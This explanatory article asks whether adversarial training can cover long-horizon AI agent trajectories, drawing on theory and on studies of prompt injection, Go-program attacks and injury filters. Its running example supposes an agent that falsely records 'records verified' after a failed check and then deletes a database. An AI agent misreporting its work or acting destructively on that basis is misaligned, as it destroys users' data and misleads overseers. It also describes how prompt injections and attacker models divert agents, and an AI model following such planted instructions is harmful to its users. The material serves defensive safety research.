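# Can adversarial training cover the trajectories of long-horizon AI agents?

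## What does it mean for adversarial training to cover an agent's trajectories?

In adversarial training, a person or a program searches for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails, and developers then train the model to behave well on them. The method was developed on image classifiers, for which an input is one picture and a failure is one wrong label. Developers now also apply it to AI agents, which are models that act over many steps, reading web pages, running programs and editing files, and that receive the result of each action before taking the next. An agent may go wrong at step 200 because of something it did at step 15. Whether adversarial training can deal with such failures depends on how much of what the agent may encounter has to appear in training. This is usually called coverage, which can mean at least four things.

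### Agents, steps and trajectories

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions that its text describes and feeds back the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this software the harness and reserves "agent" for the model together with the prompting that turns its outputs into actions. In each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an error message or the contents of a file, and produces an action.

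The full record of one run is a trajectory. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026), a paper on training language agents, writes it as an instruction $x$ followed by pairs of observations and actions. Counting the steps from 1, that gives

$$\tau = (x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_H, a_H)$$

where $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps. (Chen and colleagues define horizon slightly differently, as the number of steps that a task requires, which a clumsy agent may well exceed.) A rollout is a trajectory that someone obtains by running the agent, in a real environment or a simulated one.

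The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, gives the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$. The history is the instruction and everything the agent has seen and done up to the observation at step $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a policy is history-dependent, so the agent may act differently in two runs that have left the environment in the same condition through different sequences of steps.

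Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that takes 50 steps. In steps 1 to 11, the agent copies the records. At step 12, it checks that they all arrived intact. Over the next 28 steps, it points the company's applications at the new database, resets permissions and reads many log files. At step 41, it deletes the old copy, and in the last nine steps it tidies up and writes a summary. The deletion is safe only if the check at step 12 passed. Now suppose the check timed out, but the agent wrote "records verified" in its running notes anyway. Given those notes, deleting the original at step 41 looks like ordinary good practice, but it destroys any records that never reached the new database.

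### Search, train, search again

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, the inner maximisation searches an allowed set $S$ of changes (say, those too small for a person to notice) for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model is, as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the pictures in the data $D$. The new parameters have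 new weaknesses, so the search has to start again.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model. This guarantee covers only the set $S$ that someone specified, and it holds only if the search has found the worst case. Trying every picture in $S$ is infeasible, so Mądry and colleagues repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction that raised the loss. When they restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around a single picture, the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that a short search finds a loss about as high as the worst case, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. Their best network for handwritten digits still classified over 89% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. For small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

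For an agent the adversary disturbs an environment instead of a picture. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) the adversary pushed simulated robots about while they learned to balance or hop, and it was itself trained to push where this did most harm, so that it steered the training towards the worst trajectories. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the general case: the attacker may act on any component of the environment, from what the agent observes to how the world responds to its actions. With $\xi$ for the adversary's strategy and $\Xi$ for the strategies open to it, the problem becomes

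$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\xi \in \Xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta, \xi, x)}\big[C(\tau)\big]\Big]$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the cost of a whole trajectory. If $C$ is 1 for a run that ends in harm and 0 for any other, the innermost expectation is simply the probability that the agent fails under that attack. An expectation is needed there because the same agent, under the same attack, can act differently from one run to the next.

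Adversaries for language agents mostly work by writing text. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that writes the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the results those tools return. The agent attempts each task several times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward, which is the formula above with a sample mean in place of the expectation. The attacker in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) controls only the text at certain places in the tools' output, but it writes each piece when the run reaches that place, after seeing the agent's visible actions so far.

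Both groups also reward the agent for finishing legitimate work, because an agent that refuses every task is safe but useless. Zhang and colleagues give it 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing and −1 for falling to the attack. Idleness lowers the agent's reward without raising the attacker's, so the game is not exactly zero-sum and the min-max form is an idealisation of what the developers run.

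*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the loop as applied to a commercial product. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI trained an attacking model that drafts an injection, sends it to a simulator, receives a trace of what the browser agent would have done, and revises the draft several times before settling on a final attack. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, and resumes the search against the new version. Repeating the search matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a fixed set of attacks doesn't change with the agent.

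### The part of the input that nobody chooses

The two formulas look alike, but there is an important difference between them, and it appears when one writes out the probability of a trajectory:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \xi, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} P_\xi(o_t \mid x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The environment and the adversary determine the first factor in each step, and the agent determines the second. A trainer can show a classifier a particular altered picture directly, because the picture is the whole input. At step 41 of the database migration, however, the agent's input includes its own 40 earlier actions. An adversary can plant a sentence in a log file that the agent reads at step 30, and can slow the server down so that the check at step 12 times out, but only the agent can write "records verified" after the time-out.

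A trainer could write such a history by hand and train the model on it, but it is hard to know which histories to write. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this point about programs that learn to drive or play games by copying an expert: the situations a policy meets depend on the policy, and when the workings of the environment are unknown and complex, the only way to sample those situations is to run the policy. The situations also change during training, because each round alters $\pi_\theta$ and therefore the histories that occur at step 41. A collection of last month's mistakes may include situations the current model never gets into and omit some it has only begun to reach.

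### Four things that coverage can mean

Literally covering an agent's trajectories would mean training on every possible run. For the migration, that includes runs in which the check passes, runs in which it times out and the agent repeats it, and runs in which it times out twice, each with every possible wording of every log file. The number of runs grows exponentially with the horizon, so no developer will manage this for a realistic agent. Any less complete coverage requires an assumption about how the model generalises.

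Covering every state of the environment is easier than covering every trajectory, but it can miss histories in which the agent acts differently. For the deletion, the environment at step 41 has two states, one in which the new database is complete and one in which it is not. A developer can easily include both. But the agent cannot see directly which state it is in, so it acts on its history, and a great many histories lead to an incomplete database at step 41. The agent may hold off if its history still contains the time-out message and go ahead if its own note has replaced the message. Counting the history as part of the state, as *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) does in its formal description of a language agent, fixes this. But then every partial trajectory is a separate state, so covering the states is no easier than covering the trajectories.

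A third possibility is to train on the situations that make up most of the probability, say 99.9% of what the agent will meet. Suppose that the check times out in one migration out of 2,000. Training could then reach 99.9% without including a single time-out, but a firm that ran 10,000 migrations would see about five. The probabilities also depend on the policy and the environment, and somebody who can overload the server can make the check time out on every run. The min-max formula for agents guards against that person because it takes the worst case over $\xi$. But it only averages over the agent's own choices, so a disastrous mistake that the agent makes unprompted once in 2,000 runs adds just 0.0005 to the expected cost.

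Developers can also aim to train on some examples of every kind of failure. Wang and colleagues sort attacks into six categories (direct and indirect prompt injection, injection through tool descriptions, misinformation, harmful tool execution and jailbreaks in the user's own request) and divide these into 13 subtypes, which is a manageable number. This approach assumes that the list is complete and that training on some members of a kind protects against the rest. The first assumption is doubtful even for the migration. If the check times out by accident and the agent misreports it, there is no attacker, so the failure has no obvious place in a list of attacks.

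### The dispute

Some researchers hold that training can never present an agent with enough trajectories. One argument for this view is that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and developers' accounts also give it some support. OpenAI wrote that hostile instructions may reach its browser agent across an "effectively unbounded surface area", and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a long-running model had failed in ways its existing evaluations missed. More direct evidence comes from *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), which compared models that learned to imitate a safe teacher with models that learned from a teacher who did the same tasks while ignoring safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate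 on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. The paper explains that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, and concludes that more safety training on a subset of tasks "may be insufficient".

The opposing view is that training need not present every trajectory, because models generalise from the failures they are shown. An agent that has learned to treat instructions in a log file as mere text should do the same with log files it was not trained on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the strongest figures for this view. It describes an internal model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they trained to resist it. An early version discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The same class succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included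 GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the last one used the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. The accompanying technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that GPT-Red has so far had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, which matter most for long trajectories.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "training-situation-generalization" for the underlying assumption that a model that behaves well in the cases used for training will also behave well in the relevant situations outside training. The paper lists robustness failures among the open problems for this assumption. It also cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

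Much of the disagreement comes from the word "coverage". The exponential count is of trajectories, while OpenAI's figures are for kinds of attack, so both could be correct. How much each kind includes is still in dispute. Suppose the developers of the migration agent train it on a hundred rollouts in which the check at step 12 times out, until it keeps the old copy in all of them. They then test it on a run in which the check finishes normally but has looked at only half the tables. If the agent keeps the old copy again, it has learned something about unverified data, but if it deletes that copy, it has learned only about time-outs.

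## How many trajectories are there, and what does the count prove?

Suppose that each step of a run can turn out in $b$ ways that a tester would want to tell apart. After one step there are $b$ possible runs, after two steps there are $b \times b$, and after $H$ steps there are

$$\underbrace{b \times b \times \cdots \times b}_{H \text{ steps}} = b^H$$

With ten possible outcomes per step, the 50-step database migration has $10^{50}$ trajectories. A developer who had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4 \times 10^{26}$ by now.

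The total depends heavily on what one counts as a different outcome. If each step simply succeeds or fails, the migration has $2^{50}$ trajectories, or about $10^{15}$. At the other extreme, one could count every different token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at each draw, as a different outcome. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of only ten tokens. Most of the differences between such outputs would not affect a database. But the number of trajectories still grows exponentially with the number of steps for any $b$ above one. With ten outcomes per step, a thousand times more computing power covers only three more steps.

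### When only the current state matters

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, usually avoids this explosion by assuming that the next state depends (perhaps randomly) only on the current state and action. If the policy also depends only on the current state, a tester has at most $|S| \times |A|$ state-action pairs to examine, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, however many trajectories pass through them. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10,000 pairs, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

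There is a similar saving in the amount of training data needed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that copies an expert from $N$ recorded trajectories. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most of order $|S|H^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $H$ is the horizon. The bound depends on the number of states rather than the number of possible trajectories because the learner goes wrong only in states that none of the recordings visited. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of recordings needed for a given shortfall, but squares the number of possible trajectories.

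A language-model agent doesn't get this reduction for free. With its history counted as its state, the migration has about $1.1 \times 10^{50}$ states, slightly more than it has complete trajectories. The reduction comes back only if the agent acts on some short summary $\phi(h)$ of the history, so that

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \pi_\theta(a \mid h') \quad \text{whenever} \quad \phi(h) = \phi(h')$$

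For the migration, a sensible summary would record whether the check has passed, whether the old copy still exists and which job comes next. An agent that relies on its own false note is using a worse summary that omits the time-out. Dependence on history also makes the worst sequence of disturbances very hard to compute, because even the exact probability that one half-finished output ends in a given failure is a sum over all its possible continuations, as Yang and colleagues point out.

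### The combination lock

Theorists have a standard example of an environment in which blind search is impractical. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version in which the states form a chain with two actions available at each. One action leads to the next state and the other ends the run, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Unless it adapts its search as it goes, it has to guess all $H$ correct actions at once, so the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with $H$. The growth is still exponential if the learner mostly takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one.

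In that literature, the chain ends in a reward, which corresponds to the failure an adversary is looking for. With $A$ actions per step and $H$ steps, only one of the $A^H$ possible sequences reaches the end, so an adversary that guesses at random needs $A^H$ attempts on average. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a lock with ten actions and 100 steps, which gives random search a chance of about 1 in $10^{100}$ per attempt.

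Now suppose the lock clicks whenever an action is right. The adversary tries actions at the first step until the lock clicks, then moves on to the second step. It needs at most $A$ tries per step, or $A \times H$ in total. For 50 steps and ten actions, that is 500 tries instead of $10^{50}$. Practising on a series of easier locks can also reduce the number of tries. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes of molecules, analyses a learner that practises on locks of increasing length and starts each one with what it learned from the previous one. For a lock of $T$ steps with two actions, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $T^3$, while random exploration of only the longest lock takes about $2^T$.

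The failure in the database migration is much easier to find than the combination of a lock. It requires only the time-out, the false note and the deletion, and the other steps can go almost any way. If three steps must each turn out in one particular way, and all ten outcomes of a step are equally likely, one run in 1,000 fails. That makes $10^{47}$ failing trajectories, so a tester could find one quickly but could never list them all. The false note also gives an early sign of progress, because it appears in the record 29 steps before the deletion, and a tester can reward the adversary for the note alone. Blind search misses failures that need many exact steps and give no sign of progress until the last one.

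### Concentrability and coverability

The lock in *Kinematic State Abstraction* has $10^{100}$ action sequences but only 299 underlying states, which noisy observations conceal from the learner. Reinforcement learning theory has measures of coverage that reflect the second number and ignore the first. Let $d_h^\pi(x,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(x,a)$ be the share of the training data for that step made up of the same pair. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient, for a set $\Pi$ of policies, as

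$$C_{\text{conc}}(\mu) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi,\; h,\; x,\; a} \frac{d_h^\pi(x,a)}{\mu_h(x,a)}$$

If the coefficient is 20, no policy in the set meets any situation more than 20 times as often as the data contain it, so an error rate under any of these policies is at most 20 times the rate on the data. For example, a monitor that misjudges one action in 10,000 at each step of the training data misjudges at most one in 500 under any of them. If the data leave out a situation that some policy in the set can reach, the coefficient is infinite, and collecting more data in the same way will not lower it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that an auditor never observes a state-action pair that the sampling policy never visits, however many trajectories that policy generates.

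Coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the lowest concentrability that any choice of data could achieve, so it describes the environment and the set of policies instead of a particular dataset. Xie and colleagues note that it never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions and can be far smaller. An Atari game can put an enormous number of different pictures on the screen, but a small number of hidden game states determine what happens next, and only those count. Their main theorem concerns an existing algorithm, GOLF, which doesn't know what the ideal data would look like. Over $T$ runs, its total shortfall from the best policy is, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, at most of order

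$$H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T}$$

The average shortfall per run therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many runs halve the bound.

Xie and colleagues prove an equivalent definition of the coverability coefficient. For each step, it adds up the highest probability with which any policy in the set could reach each state-action pair, and the coefficient is the largest of these sums. When an agent's state is its history, random variation that the agent cannot influence does not increase the sum, because the probabilities of all possible wordings of a log file, for example, add up to one. But for every sequence of actions, there is a policy that takes it with certainty, so if all policies are allowed, the agent's own choices bring the sum at the last step to $A^H$, which is again exponential in the number of steps.

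Each policy's probabilities at a step add up to one, so the sum for $m$ policies is at most $m$. Data pooled in equal parts from five versions of an agent therefore cover those five versions with a coefficient of at most five, however long the runs are. But training on the data produces a sixth version, and this bound does not apply to it.

The theorem also assumes completeness, which means roughly that the learner's family of functions can represent every estimate of future reward that the algorithm computes. For one class of noisy environments, Xie and colleagues call their result a "luckiness" guarantee, because it is unclear how to construct a suitable family for every case. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs combination locks that have small coverability, and proves that under weaker assumptions no algorithm can learn them from a reasonable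 number of samples. The shortfall is also an average over runs, so even a perfect guarantee of this kind would do little to rule out a disaster that happens once in 100,000 runs.

### What clean test runs establish

Random testing gives a bound on the failure rate that needs no assumption about states at all. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

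$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ten thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 300 in a million. The formula does not include the number of possible trajectories, so the bound is as good for an agent with $10^{50}$ possible trajectories as for one with a dozen. But the bound holds only for runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, and an attacker who changes the environment changes that distribution.

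Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, stress the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time. By the formula above, the first claim takes 3,000 clean runs to support and the second takes 300,000. Adversarial training needs failures to train on as well as a bound on their rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that failed in about 3.6 runs out of 10,000. At that rate, ordinary testing takes roughly 2,800 runs to produce one failure and about 280,000 to produce 100.

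Long horizons make a low failure rate harder to reach. If each step fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, a run of $H$ steps fails with probability $1-(1-q)^H$. A 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per step becomes a 9.5% chance over 1,000 steps. To keep the chance for the whole run at 1 in 10,000, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

Developers can make test runs resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased OpenAI models on realistic conversation contexts. For categories of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they predicted the rates in production substantially better than their baselines. This method makes tests more representative but doesn't solve the problem of small samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language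 Models* (2026) notes that it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

One way to go beyond the sample is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. Even if a hundred queries all produce refusals, some may have much higher elicitation probabilities than others. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points for the highest scores usually lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment.

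When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under system prompts it had not yet received. Their predictions of the maximum probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical model. These questions were multiple-choice, and they warn that the answers may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their evaluations, and they drew both from the same distribution.

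Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the straight-line method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and its forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tried. A forecast is especially likely to be too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built a small example in which an agent has to reach a goal on a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the common layouts contain none. An evaluation on 96 layouts usually includes no layouts with traps, while a deployment on 1,920 includes about three. The agent's scores on layouts without traps were a poor predictor of how it would do on layouts with them.

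Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the agent until the forecast became accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14 and also reduced the worst losses. The training data had to include trapped layouts, so someone had to know that traps existed. They believe this was the first use of the forecasting method outside language-model behaviour. The agent was a small network that could see its whole grid, which is very different from a language model with a shell and a database password.

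Another approach is importance sampling, in which a tester draws runs from an altered model $q$ that fails more often than the original model $p$, then corrects for the alteration by giving each run $\tau$ the weight $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model by adding vectors to its internal activations. This method can estimate probabilities of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain testing needs. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's parameters, and have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the tests they could check most easily, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

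They worked with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that long trajectories cause problems. Each run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token run differs from one by a factor of about 21,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the altered model seldom takes some important route to the failure, even if it often fails by other routes.

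Multilevel splitting breaks the search for a rare failure into stages. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains, the tester ranks runs by a score, keeps those that pass a first threshold, generates variations on them, and repeats this with higher thresholds. A one-in-a-million event can then be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. This works if the score rises as a run approaches the failure. For agents such a score may not exist, because, as Yang and colleagues observe, the natural description of a failure is often yes or no, such as whether the agent deleted important data. One could train a model to supply the score, but if the failure occurs once in a million runs, a million ordinary runs would provide only about one example to learn from.

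### What the count rules out

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the input space may be too large to search thoroughly, so methods that depend on finding bad inputs cannot make developers confident that a system will never behave catastrophically. The number of trajectories supports this argument for agents if that confidence has to come from search alone. Nobody can enumerate $10^{50}$ trajectories, and unstructured search will not find a failure that occurs in only a handful of them.

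A policy could still be safe on all of them. For the migration, one simple safe rule is never to delete the old copy unless the harness itself has recorded that the check covered every table and passed. If the harness's record is reliable, this rule prevents the premature deletion in all $10^{50}$ trajectories, including those that no tester has imagined. The number of trajectories would be an obstacle only if the agent had to learn each one separately.

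Image classifiers don't need a training example for every possible picture. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are about $10^{1888}$ such images, far more than there are trajectories of the migration. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 of them, and it still classified most of the test digits correctly under attack. The same method did much worse on colour photographs, so a developer can't tell whether adversarial training will work just from knowing that there are too many possibilities to list.

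## Does training on some failures protect against others?

The number of possible trajectories matters much less if a model trained on a few thousand failures also avoids failures it never saw. Researchers test this by training a model on one set of attacks and then trying a different kind of attack. The result depends a good deal on how much effort goes into the new attack and whether the attacker can practise against the trained model.

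### A filter for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with language models by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. A program read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the researchers wanted a filter to reject any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. They used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because people can recognise it without special training. The filter, a language model with 304 million parameters, judges each passage in one step, with no history of earlier actions.

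Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version of their filter on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand that described injuries but got past the filter. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter still accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on all the attacks so far, removing an equal number of ordinary passages to keep the training set the same size.

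Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67). Filters trained only on the handwritten and paraphrased attacks already took longer to beat with the tool, so some of the protection carried over from one style of attack to another. The final filter also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier filters. But the attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had probably been there from the start and remained after three rounds of training.

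A contractor could find about 37 failures in an eight-hour day before the training and still about 18 after it. The later failures tended to be milder. In one sample of ten found against the final filter, the worst only implied that a character's father had died at some earlier time. But when Ziegler and colleagues attacked the filter themselves, they found direct injuries again, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. Ordinary testing would have missed the effect of the training, since every version of the filter let through two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a random test set.

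### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent trained solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. Its method, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, misjudge how safe the ring is, and lose it. Human players can easily learn to avoid this.

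Go is closer to an agent's situation than the injury filter is, because KataGo gets into the losing position partly through its own earlier moves. Go is also a favourable setting for robustness, because the attacker can make only legal moves and defending against attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

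In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced one of these defences by starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. In another defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. They also built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

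The table gives the results for newly trained attackers. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked.

| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's win rate (visits per move by the defender) |
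|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with handwritten positions | Cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023, with handwritten positions | "Gift" attack | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from both attacks above | Cyclic | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
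| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) |

This training protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced. The original attacker lost all 400 of its games against one version trained on the handwritten positions, at 1,600 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that after further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, and it also beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions still won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% as much computation as training the defended program. The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. At 4,096 visits, the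 new attacker won only 4% of its games, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program.

The gift attack was a new kind of failure. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then blocks its planned recapture. But most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were cyclic, like the original. The rings differed in size and position, and in the shape of the small group inside. Humans find these differences subtle and can defend against each variant about equally well, but KataGo had to learn to defend against them more or less separately. A tester working from a list of failure types might therefore have ticked off "cyclic attack" after the first round and wrongly assumed that KataGo could handle the other variants.

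Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still eventually protect a Go program against all of them, because they found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so finding attacks more efficiently would allow training on a wider variety. They also suggest training against a population of opponents with different strategies.

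The record of image classifiers is less encouraging. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by a computer-security researcher, describes about ten years of research and 9,000 papers on defending them. On a standard set of small photographs, the best accuracy under attack had hardly improved in four years. The speaker also broke a published defence by changing one character in its test code, so that the attack moved the picture in the opposite direction. The classifier's accuracy under this attack was 5%, compared with 92% on clean pictures. A defence can appear to transfer only because its testers have not tried an attack that suits it. The speaker warns that this is harder to check for language models, which lack a standard attack as dependable as the one for images.

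### When more attacks protect less

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attack generator that succeeds more often also supplies better training data. It covers prompt injection through emails, web pages and tool output. The researchers trained two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 steps each against a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The training set contained 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a collection of simulated jobs for agents. Each pair combined a user's goal with an attacker's goal.

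PISmith made the agent carry out the attacker's task at least once in 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of the pairs and collected 4,282. He et al. then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the agent on each set of injections, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

He et al. tested the trained agents on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject uses prewritten text that imitates the markers separating speakers in a conversation. TAP and Genetic use a second language model to rewrite an injection up to about 250 times for each task, based on how the agent responded to earlier versions. The highest success rate among the three attacks was 47.5% against the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the one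 trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy actions recorded on versions of the tasks without injections. Each cell of the table gives the worst-case attack success rate, followed by the share of 97 attack-free tasks that the agent completed. Before training, that share was 61.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.2% for Llama-8B.

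| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5%; 54.6% | 47.5%; 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0%; 49.5% | 12.5%; 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0%; 29.9% | 27.5%; 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0%; 15.5% | 20.0%; 16.5% |

Training on PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. With 40 test pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points. The large gap on Qwen3-4B is 19 pairs against 11, while the two gaps on Llama-8B are only one and two pairs, which could easily be chance. He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs from those on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on ordinary tasks. Still,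 doubling the generator's success rate did not reliably improve protection.

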